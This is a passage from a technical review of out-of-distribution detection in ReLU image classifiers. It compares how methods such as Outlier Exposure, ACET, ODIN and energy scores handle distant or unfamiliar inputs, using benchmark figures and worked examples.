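Most of these detectors accept nearly every distant input. The same networks did much better on ordinary benchmarks, which average the results over six sets of images and noise within the normal pixel range. Compared with ordinary training, Outlier Exposure reduced average FPR95 on these benchmarks from 51.1% to 11.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 23.7% to 1.7% for house numbers. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, from 77.2% to 60.2%. For CIFAR-10, the worst-case variant scored 15.1% and energy fine-tuning 15.6%.

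The clearest comparison uses the same kind of noise at two scales. The CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure accepted 0.0% of uniform noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but 100% when those values were multiplied by 10,000. For the house-number network, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0% to 99.4%. Low confidence on nearby noise therefore did not mean low confidence on the same pattern farther away.

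The networks were usually more confident on distant noise than on real data. For CIFAR-10, AUROC was 3.6% with Outlier Exposure and 3.4% with ordinary training, so in about 96% of pairs, the scaled noise received higher confidence than the photograph. Moving the confidence threshold can't fix this because the ranking is almost completely reversed.

### The exceptions

Digits are the exception for scaled noise, as they were with ACET, but the improvement with Outlier Exposure was unreliable. Its FPR95 of 56.6% has an error bar of about 20 points, which suggests that some training runs rejected most of the scaled noise and others accepted most of it. When Rashid and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a network after ordinary training, FPR95 on scaled noise was 99.0%.

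The improvement also disappeared in random directions, where the digit network accepted 99.8% of the inputs. These inputs were 10,000 units from the origin, much closer than the scaled noise images of 784 pixels, which were about 160,000 units away.

A likely reason is that valid images have no negative pixel values, so all the training outliers lie in the same small part of the space as the noise. Training can flatten the logits there and leave them steep elsewhere. A random direction has negative values for about half of the pixels, so it usually leads where no training outlier could be. ACET's huge factor for digits might also be specific to noise directions, because Hein and colleagues' scaling test used only those.

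The pattern was reversed for house numbers. Outlier Exposure made no difference on scaled noise but lowered the figure in random directions to 85.4%, with an error bar of 7.6 points. The size of this improvement is unclear because Rashid and colleagues report two results for ordinary training on this test, 99.8% in the main results and 92.8% in the appendix.

Energy fine-tuning did best on clothing and worst almost everywhere else. On the other four datasets, its AUROC was 0.0% for both kinds of distant input, so practically every distant input scored as more familiar than every real image. Far from the data, the energy is close to the negative of the largest logit. If any class's logit has a positive slope along a ray, the energy falls without limit, and inputs seem more familiar the further out they are. The energy rises only if every slope is negative, which may have happened in some directions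 for clothing.

Rashid and colleagues tested a single distance, so their results don't show where confidence starts to rise. Hein and colleagues' scaling test suggests that it could rise at a much shorter distance. For the colour image datasets, every median scaling factor was below 50, even with ACET. No camera produces a pixel value of 10,000, so these inputs test how networks extrapolate and aren't a realistic threat to an image classifier.

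Adjusting the softmax after training doesn't help this far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues' proof implies. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) tested networks with a single fixed set of weights on far-away inputs chosen adversarially. Average confidence was at least 99.5% for classifiers of digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. Temperature scaling lowered these averages by at most 0.3 percentage points.

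### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons of outlier detectors tend to use inputs within the normal range of pixel values. *RankOOD* (2025), for instance, tests on outliers that are "far" only because their content is unfamiliar. Rashid and colleagues' results therefore still seem to be the most direct evidence about outlier training at great distances from the training data.

Tang and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 classifiers on uniform noise within the pixel range. An ordinary classifier averaged 87% confidence on this noise. CEDA and ACET both reduced the average to the 10% minimum, and Outlier Exposure reduced it to 26%. These results confirm that the methods work on nearby noise, but Tang and colleagues didn't scale the noise up.

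Training a network to be uncertain over a large set of images can evidently also lower its confidence on inputs it should still classify, while leaving its confidence on distant inputs unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure to one with ordinary training. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with unfamiliar classes, although the results depended on the choice of training outliers. But it made the network worse at handling familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

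*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers a more practical case, a ReLU classifier that receives a brain scan and a time. Forecasting further ahead increases the time but leaves the scan unchanged, much like Ulmer and Cinà's case of a single growing input. For a given patient, the scan adds a constant to the first layer, so confidence still approaches one as the time grows.

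This result isn't specific to outlier training, but it shows that the training outliers would have to cover unusual times as well as unusual scans. Unusual scans paired with ordinary times could teach the network to be uncertain about unusual scans, but they would do little to control how its logits change with time. Its forecasts for an ordinary patient could still become more and more confident at later times.

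## Images and other bounded inputs

Theorem 3.1 requires inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the data, and images can't. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the possible images fill a box with one dimension per pixel value. A ray from the all-black image soon leaves this box. For example, if the brightest pixel value in an image is 0.5, we can double all the pixel values but not triple them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a network that is uncertain about every unfamiliar image, though it gives no reason to expect one.

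Inside the box of allowed inputs, the gap between any two logits has a largest possible value, because a ReLU network's logits change continuously with the input. Confidence therefore can't get arbitrarily close to one, but it can still be misleadingly high. With ten classes, if nine logits are tied, the tenth has to exceed them by only about 5.1 to give 95% confidence.

A classifier also needs large gaps between its logits to make confident predictions. In a two-class problem, going from 99% cat to 99% dog changes the gap by 9.2. Two 32-by-32 colour images are at most 55 units apart, so the gap must change by at least 0.17 per unit on average along the straight line from one such image to the other. Outlier training therefore can't flatten the logits across the whole box, and at best can confine the steep parts to regions near the labelled images.

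The same reasoning applies to other inputs with fixed limits, such as digital audio, and to inputs we limit ourselves. Suppose a hospital's software caps body weight at 200 kg. If somebody enters a 70 kg patient's weight in grams, the classifier receives 200 instead of 70,000, so it can't become certain just because the number is enormous. But the mistake now looks like a very heavy patient, and the classifier may be confident about that patient too.

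### Noise, and a search around noise

Hein and colleagues designed their two methods, CEDA and ACET, for this bounded setting. CEDA trains the network to be uncertain on blurred noise images. ACET does the same, but first alters each image to raise the network's confidence. The test used fresh noise images of the same kind, then searched around each one for an image on which the network was more confident. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3, as in ACET's training, but it took 200 steps instead of 40. The table gives average confidence before and after the search.

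| Labelled data | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.3% → 100% | 10.0% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 16.2% |
| House numbers | 72.0% → 100% | 10.0% → 94.6% | 10.0% → 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% → 100% | 10.0% → 98.5% | 10.0% → 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% → 100% | 1.0% → 98.5% | 1.0% → 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, CEDA reduced confidence on noise to the minimum, but the search raised it back to 98.5%. A detector with the usual 95% threshold would have accepted 98% of the images the search found with CEDA, and 0.8% with ACET.

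It may seem odd that a network can be uncertain on practically all random noise and nearly certain on images close to it. The reason is that an image has so many pixels. Suppose the ten logits are equal on some noise image, and the gap between one class and the other nine changes by only 0.01 when a single pixel value changes by 1. If we randomly raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by 0.3, the effects mostly cancel. The gap typically moves by about 0.17, which changes confidence from 10% to less than 12%. If every value instead moves in the direction that helps, the effects add up to

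$$0.3 \times 3{,}072 \times 0.01 \approx 9.2$$

and confidence reaches 99.9%. In a real network the slopes differ between pixels and change along the way, so the search has to take many small steps. But random sampling is a poor way to find such images, and that is how CEDA looks for them.

Digits were an exception, since CEDA resisted the search even better than ACET did, but this may depend on the details of training. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, the search raised CEDA's average confidence to 76% for digits but only to 43% for CIFAR-10. ACET's confidence stayed at the minimum on all five of their datasets, so its resistance to this search seems the more dependable result.

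### From noise to photographs

As the FPR95 figures showed, CEDA and ACET helped a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers but not with CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Its average confidence stayed at about 76% on CIFAR-100 images with all three kinds of training, and changed by less than two percentage points on classrooms and photographs of other objects.

A classifier trained on house numbers benefited more. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 73% to 55% with CEDA and 44% with ACET, and on images of classrooms it fell from 72% to 36% and 15%. With ACET, a digit classifier's confidence fell from 65% to 24% on images of clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters. Noise training seems to work when the test images lack the features that distinguish the labelled classes, but it doesn't help much with letters, which are made of the same strokes as digits.

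The benefit may disappear for larger problems. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on five collections of unfamiliar photographs. CEDA and ACET changed average confidence by at most 1.2 percentage points on any of them, and ACET made FPR95 slightly worse on all five. An ImageNet classifier has to use fine detail to tell 1,000 classes apart, and blurred noise contains little of it.

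ACET did help close to the data. Hein and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test photographs by up to 0.1 per pixel to fool each classifier. Average confidence on these photographs was 100% with ordinary training and with CEDA, but 63% with ACET, although ACET had never trained on altered photographs. The detector still accepted 59% of the altered test photographs with ACET.

### Scaled noise clipped to the pixel range

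The test described earlier scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, which usually required pixel values above 1. In another version, Hein and colleagues kept the images within the valid range by setting every value above 1 back to 1, then counted how often the network was still more than 95% confident.

If the original pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying them by $\alpha$ and clipping the results at 1 leaves a share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of them at 1. The table includes this share at the median factor for each network.

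| Labelled data | Overconfident, ordinary training | Overconfident, ACET | Values clipped to 1, ordinary training | Values clipped to 1, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.7% | 0.0% | 33% | 100% |
| House numbers | 99.9% | 50.2% | 96% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 3.4% | 88% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 90% | 90% |

After ordinary training, almost every clipped image still received a confident prediction. These are valid images, so a network can be confident about meaningless inputs even when all their pixel values are within the allowed range. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because clipping moves the input off the ray.

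ACET did much better, but the two networks were tested on different images. For digits, ACET's median factor was $3.0 \times 10^{15}$. With a factor that large, clipping turns any noise image into a plain white square, so at least half of the 10,000 trials tested essentially the same image. The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because both networks had a median factor of 9.9. ACET reduced the share of overconfident predictions there from 99.8% to zero.

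ACET failed most clearly on house numbers, where its network was more than 95% confident on half of the clipped images. These images were mostly white with a few darker specks. ACET trains on blurred noise that uses the full range from dark to light, so its training probably included few images like these. These confident predictions turned up without any search around the noise.

### Attacks on Outlier Exposure

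Meinke and Hein ran a similar search against Outlier Exposure, which trains on a large collection of real images. They searched a region around each of 200 images of uniform noise, taking 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. They used regions where their own model, CCU, guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1 times the minimum, and checked that these contained no training or test images.

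A search counted as successful if it found an image on which the classifier was more confident than on the median real image. Against Outlier Exposure, the search succeeded every time on all five datasets. The table gives the AUROC for telling real images from noise before and after the search.

| Labelled data | Outlier Exposure, plain noise | Outlier Exposure, after search | ACET, after search |
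|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 35.2% | 100% |
| Clothing | 97.6% | 35.7% | 100% |
| House numbers | 100% | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.1% | 2.5% | 95.8% |

For house numbers and CIFAR-10, nearly every image the search found scored above every real photograph. For digits and clothing, the images it found scored above the median real image but not above all the real images.

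Tang and colleagues' later results vary more across datasets. With Outlier Exposure, their search reached an average confidence of 91% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for clothing, but only 26% for digits and 22% for house numbers. The house-number result is hard to reconcile with Meinke and Hein's, where the search never failed. A weaker search or a different training run could explain the difference, and a failed search doesn't prove that no images get high confidence.

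The same experiments suggest that Outlier Exposure and ACET solve different problems. Meinke and Hein gave both methods outliers from the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, with ACET searching around those images instead of around noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier was then tested on real photographs:

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | ACET | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
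| Classrooms | 91.9% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| House numbers | 95.8% | 93.7% | 98.8% |

Outlier Exposure raised AUROC on all three, while ACET lowered it slightly but resisted the search better. The better method therefore depends on whether anybody is trying to fool the classifier. A broken camera may produce noise, but it's very unlikely to set thousands of pixels to the values a search would choose, as an attacker can. Meinke and Hein argue that evaluations of outlier detectors should routinely include such worst-case searches.

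### Why confidence often works on images

Without an attacker, even an ordinarily trained classifier is usually less confident about unfamiliar images, although plots in two dimensions suggest that confidence should be useless far from the data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) proposes an explanation based on the features that feed the last layer.

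Write $h$ for the list of features and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$. If we ignore the constants, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \|h\|\,\|w_k\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_k$. The length measures how strongly the input activates the features. The angle measures how well their combination matches the class.

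Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks tend to have weight vectors of similar length, spread out almost evenly. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is roughly $-1/(K-1)$. If this holds exactly, the weight vectors have length 1, and all the classes except the leading one are tied, confidence becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\|h\|\left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

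with $\theta$ as the angle to the leading class. Here are some invented values for ten classes:

| Input | $\|h\|$ | $\cos\theta$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9998 |
| Weaker features | 4 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Weaker features in an unusual combination | 4 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| The previous input with every pixel multiplied by 10 | 40 | 0.6 | Above 0.999999 |

Training shapes the features to respond to what distinguishes the labelled classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains less of this distinguishing content, or combines it in ways that don't fit any one class. Either difference lowers the confidence computed by this formula.

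The last row shows why this is compatible with Theorem 3.1. In a ReLU network without constants, scaling up the input lengthens the features without changing their angle, so it can make up for weak features. Inside the box, inputs can't be scaled up much, so content matters more than distance. Pearce and colleagues argue that this makes two-dimensional plots misleading, because with only two input numbers, the most obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training example, and there is hardly anything to extract features from.

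They tested the idea on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels. They drew more than 100 million random patterns and picked out those with the highest confidence for each digit. These patterns were noisy but had features reminiscent of the digits, as we'd expect if the network filters for such features. However, the test covered only about one in $10^{16}$ of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns. As the searches around noise showed, a random sample can miss confident predictions that a deliberate search finds easily.

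### Drift towards a constant output

Kang and colleagues observed a pattern that fits this account. Across eight datasets, the classifier's predictions tended to shift from varied outputs towards the average training label as the test set became less familiar. They measured unfamiliarity by training a separate small model to tell the test set apart from the training data and seeing how easily it succeeded.

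Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number together with its likely spread. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted spread grew towards the value that would be best for a network that ignored its input. Because this output grew, the whole explanation can't be that unfamiliar inputs shrink every output towards zero, which would produce equal probabilities by accident.

They proposed that unfamiliar inputs match the trained weights less well, so the network's constants dominate its output. In support, they found that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and that the less familiar an input is, the more its features lie outside those directions.

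This mechanism can also fail. When a network predicted people's ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but away from it if they had speckled noise. The noise made the network's features larger and its age estimates higher. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore activate features that normally detect something else, and the searches around noise are meant to find such inputs.

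The constant can also be a confident prediction. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, the average label is 95% healthy, and a classifier that drifts towards it will confidently label unfamiliar scans healthy. Outlier training with a uniform target would pull the same outputs towards 50%. Kang and colleagues instead suggest choosing a training objective whose constant solution is a cautious action. In one test, they gave 1 point for a correct label, deducted 4 for a wrong one, and gave nothing for declining to answer. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never declined.

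### How much extrapolation matters on images

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much of the error in outlier detection comes from extrapolation. They trained standard image classifiers on each of five datasets, using the other four as outliers. Scoring inputs by entropy gave an average AUROC of 88.4%. Replacing entropy with a score based on how common the input's features were in the training data raised the average to 92.6%.

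They attributed the gain of 4.2 points mainly to softmax extrapolation, in which outliers have features far from the training features but still produce a confident output. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, in which the network gives an outlier almost the same features as a real image, so no score based on those features could separate the two.

The split is approximate, because the 4.2 points also include cases where the labelled classes overlap, and a better model of the features might have moved some of the 7.4 points into the first group. Still, extrapolation seems to cause less than half of the error on these benchmarks, even though it causes nearly all of the error on noise multiplied by 10,000.

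Networks pretrained on ImageNet largely avoided both problems, with an average AUROC of 99.5% for entropy and 100% for the feature score. But that test was easy because the five datasets, which contained satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean leaves, have little in common.

Feature overlap may also explain why outlier training can help on images even though it fails far from the training data. Outlier training changes the features as well as the last layer, so the network can learn to separate outliers whose features would otherwise overlap with those of in-distribution images. We expect this to work best for outliers that resemble those used in training.

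### Outlier Exposure on current benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, lets us check this. For the two CIFAR datasets, the training outliers were photographs from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the test outliers. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the training outliers came from the other 800 classes. The table shows AUROC for classifiers trained with outliers and for the ordinary confidence baseline, averaged over three training runs.

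| Labelled data | Near outliers, baseline | Near outliers, Outlier Exposure | Far outliers, baseline | Far outliers, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The gain was smaller on far outliers than on near ones in all three cases. For CIFAR-100, it was 8.0 points on near outliers and 3.7 on far ones. For ImageNet, there was a gain of 1.5 points on near outliers and a loss of 1.1 on far ones. So even within the pixel range, training for uncertainty helped less on images that looked less like the labelled data.

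Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them, so similarity to the labelled data may not be the direct cause. TinyImageNet, one of the near test sets for CIFAR-100, comes from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. The far test sets include digits and textures, which look very different from ImageNet images. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, which used house numbers as outliers, suggests that training with digits and textures as outliers instead might well reverse the pattern.

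Methods that use no outliers sometimes did better than Outlier Exposure on the far sets. For CIFAR-100, G-ODIN reached 85.7%, compared with 81.4% for Outlier Exposure. For the ImageNet subset, ASH, which prunes and adjusts the features of an ordinarily trained network, reached 93.9%, compared with 89.0% for Outlier Exposure.

In Tang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Outlier Exposure did not help on similar images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with it accepted 67% of CIFAR-100 images at the usual threshold, slightly more than the 65% after ordinary training. It did help on dissimilar outliers, reducing the share accepted from 60% to 32% on house numbers and from 66% to 51% on textures. This is the opposite of the OpenOOD pattern. The CIFAR-100 result also conflicts with Meinke and Hein's AUROC of 95.3% on the same dataset, and with the FPR95 of about 20% on near outliers in *AOE*. As with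 CEDA and ACET, the comparison may understate how well Outlier Exposure, the older method, works.

There is less evidence for large classifiers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Outlier Exposure on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because training outliers that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find, and no method of this kind had yet succeeded at that scale. Tang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison also omits Outlier Exposure.

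## What a confidence threshold can and cannot detect

A confidence threshold can catch an outlier only if the network is less confident on it than on most familiar inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the network's confidence was 0.993 both on the labelled example at $x = 1$ and at $x = 5$, two units past the training outlier. Any threshold that accepts $x = 1$ therefore also accepts $x = 5$ and everything further out, where confidence is even higher.

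Many apparent remedies still rank inputs in the same order as confidence does. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have the same FPR95. A new score can therefore do better only if it orders some inputs differently. With two classes, entropy always falls as confidence rises, so a detector that flags high entropy makes the same mistakes as one that flags low confidence.

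### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 10$, the gap of 5 between the logits in the example becomes 0.5 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 5$, and both confidences fall from 0.993 to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.622$$

At $x = 7$ the gap falls from 10 to 1, which gives a confidence of 0.731. To keep accepting the labelled example, we would have to lower the threshold to 0.622, which would again accept both distant points.

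With more than two classes, temperature can change the ranking, and on images this often helps. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN that uses temperatures as high as 1,000. They noticed that a network's logits for a photograph of a dog tend to be high for "dog", nearly as high for "cat" and much lower for "truck". An unfamiliar photograph more often has one fairly high logit and nine similar ones below it. Here are two invented inputs of this kind, with ten classes:

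| Input | Gaps below the top logit | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1 for cat, 10 for the other eight | 0.731 | 0.1008 |
| Unfamiliar photograph | 4 for all nine | 0.858 | 0.1004 |

At $T = 1$, the top class's confidence depends mostly on its gap to the runner-up, so the resemblance between dogs and cats keeps the familiar photograph from scoring higher than the unfamiliar one. At a very high temperature, the ranking depends only on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 9 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar photograph. The confidences are all close to 0.1, but a detector needs only their order. Salehi and colleagues point out that this use of temperature differs from calibration, which needs much milder values.

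The average gap between the top logit and the others doesn't help detect inputs far from the training data. Along a ray, each gap eventually grows at a constant rate or stays the same, so the average usually grows without limit.

ODIN also alters the input before scoring it. It moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

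For small $\varepsilon$, this step raises the log of the confidence by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same confidence, so the step makes the two groups easier to separate by confidence.

Hein and colleagues object that the step goes in the wrong direction for distant inputs, because it makes an already confident prediction more confident. The one-dimensional example is an extreme case. A step of 0.1 outwards from $x = 5$ raises the gap from 5 to 5.25, and the confidence at $T = 10$ from 0.622 to 0.628. But the labelled example at $x = 1$ sits on a peak, where a step either way lowers confidence. ODIN would therefore rank the distant outlier above the labelled example, although the two were tied before the step.

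On photographs, ODIN's results depend heavily on the network and the outliers. In Liang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet photographs, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% with one network design and from 38.9% to 23.4% with another. When they trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN lowered it only from 84.1% to 81.1%. In *EOOD*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured a drop from 78% to 59% for one CIFAR-100 network, but only from 79.7% to 79.4% for an ImageNet network.

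Liang and colleagues also tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, although they report that which outliers they used for tuning seems to matter little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticises tuning separately for each dataset and proposes a way to choose $\varepsilon$ without outliers. Lee and colleagues ran ODIN on classifiers trained with the confidence loss and concluded that this training improved both ODIN and the plain threshold.

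### Energy and the maximum logit

Two popular scores, the largest logit and the negative energy $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The negative energy is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the others.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number. The network's confidence was 1.0 on the first and 0.99 on the second, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The scores are related by

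$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Replacing confidence with energy reduced average FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on images of textures and house numbers.

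The maximum logit helps most when a classifier has many similar classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) argues that a network may split its probability among several similar classes when the exact class is hard to determine, even if the image is familiar. For a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76% to 86%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, whose classes are more distinct. *CORE* (2026) compared confidence, energy and the maximum logit across eight outlier datasets and found average results within two points of each other.

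Far from the data, confidence depends on the difference between the slopes of the logits, while the other two scores depend on the largest slope. The table shows three rays for a two-class network at $\alpha = 100$, with all offsets set to zero.

| Slopes of the two logits | Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 50 and 20 | Nearly 1 | 50 |
| −0.2 and −0.5 | −20 and −50 | Nearly 1 | −20 |
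| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

On the second ray, the maximum logit falls with distance and eventually flags the input, but confidence never does. On the third ray, only confidence eventually flags the input. On the first ray, which is probably the most common kind, neither score flags it.

There is reason to expect at least one rising logit in an ordinarily trained network. The gradients of cross-entropy and of the KL term ($p_k - 1/K$) with respect to the logits both sum to zero over the classes, so a step of plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors unchanged. If that sum starts near zero, the slopes of the logits along any ray also sum to roughly zero, and they can't all be negative. Other optimisers can break this balance. Energy fine-tuning breaks it by design, which may be why it did well on distant inputs for one dataset but failed almost completely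 on most of the others.

Training on outliers with a uniform target also does little to help these scores detect outliers. With two classes, logits of (0, 0) and (50, 50) both match the target exactly. The KL term depends only on the differences between the logits, so it can make a network unconfident on an outlier without lowering the maximum logit.

One way around the ranking problem is to flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. If no familiar input has a maximum logit above 20, a logit of 50 is suspicious. This would catch inputs far enough from the training data. But as an input moves outward, its maximum logit passes through the range seen on familiar inputs, and the detector accepts it there. In the one-dimensional example, a limit on the gap between the logits could flag $x = 7$ but not $x = 5$.

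### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

If one network extrapolates badly, several networks might still disagree about a distant input. A common measure of disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If three of five networks assign probability 1 to cat and the other two assign probability 1 to dog, the average prediction is (0.6, 0.4), with an entropy of 0.67. The individual entropies are zero, so the mutual information is 0.67. If all five assign probability 1 to cat, the mutual information is zero, as it would be for a cat like those in the training data.

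Ulmer and Cinà proved that mutual information settles at a fixed value as one number in the input grows, under the same slope condition as for confidence and entropy. The same is true of class variance, which measures how much the networks' probabilities for each class vary. The result also covers Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random units of a single network. The fixed value can still be high, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection. For example, if five networks chose between two classes independently and at random far from the data, all five would agree only one time in 16.

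Networks trained on the same data don't extrapolate independently. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots of the two half-moons, an ordinary ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both had large, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that detection could work with diverse enough networks but is often unreliable in practice.

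*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a different objection to ensembles. Disagreement between plausible models reflects a shortage of labelled data, so it should shrink as the data grow, whether or not outliers exist. In one experiment, a linear layer with an approximate probability distribution over its weights learned to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet network. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and outlier detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

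This is convincing for a linear layer, whose weights a large dataset can determine, but less so for a whole network. The two networks in the one-dimensional example agree at every training point but not beyond the outliers, and no amount of extra data between the outliers would help us decide which network to prefer. More data could therefore leave a lot of disagreement far from the training points if the training procedure found both kinds of network.

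### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Low confidence can mean that the input is familiar but ambiguous, like a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog, or that it is unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) calls the first case a "known-unknown" and the second an "unknown-unknown". The distinction matters because a doctor might order a sharper scan in the first case, but in the second the patient may have a disease the classifier wasn't trained to recognize.

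Malinin and Gales's Dirichlet prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. The distribution has one parameter per class, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. If there are two classes and both logits are 0, both parameters are 1, and every split of the probability between the classes is equally plausible. If both logits are 4, both parameters are about 55, and only splits near half and half are plausible. The first output suits an unfamiliar input and the second an ambiguous one, but softmax turns both into (0.5, 0.5).

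The distinction depends on the sum of the parameters, whose logarithm is the negative energy. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* points out that ordinary cross-entropy doesn't depend on this sum, so the resulting uncertainty estimate is meaningless. A prior network has to learn this sum from outliers, with a flat distribution as the target. Ideally the outliers would cover everything outside the labelled data, but that is impossible, so Malinin and Gales used another real dataset. This leaves the same gap in coverage as outlier training with a uniform target.

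*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows how often the two causes of low confidence are confused. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and classifiers are much less certain about these than about other familiar images. AUROC was only about 60% for distinguishing these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes.

Networks made the opposite mistake just as often, giving confident predictions on outliers. They were as certain about pictures of striped textures as about real ImageNet photographs, and a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 image models and three outlier datasets, a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepted 66.5% of outliers on average (the FPR95). Entropy, energy and the maximum logit each averaged over 60%. In a test on text, a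 language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then given outlier sentence pairs written about image captions. A threshold set the same way accepted about 95% of them, as a random score would.

### The misspecification critique

The same paper argues that these errors have a common source. A classifier that learns to separate cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has some of those features, the classifier can confidently label it a cat or a dog, even though it looks nothing like either. Confidence measures uncertainty about which known class is right, but detecting an outlier requires determining whether the input came from the training distribution. The paper calls the whole approach misspecified and argues that a better score or a larger model is unlikely to fix it.

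Outlier Exposure tries to address this by giving the network examples from outside the known classes. According to the paper, however, the network can still output only the known classes, and the features that separate familiar images from one set of outliers often don't separate them from another. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, which used ImageNet photographs as training outliers, Outlier Exposure helped on most benchmarks but not on handwritten digits.

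The paper also tested the network on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, using two other photograph collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and heavy compression. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy on these inputs by over 10% compared with ordinary training, averaged over three training runs, and lowered accuracy on ordinary test images too. Both photograph collections include images from ImageNet, the source of the training outliers, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about that style of picture, but that wouldn't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

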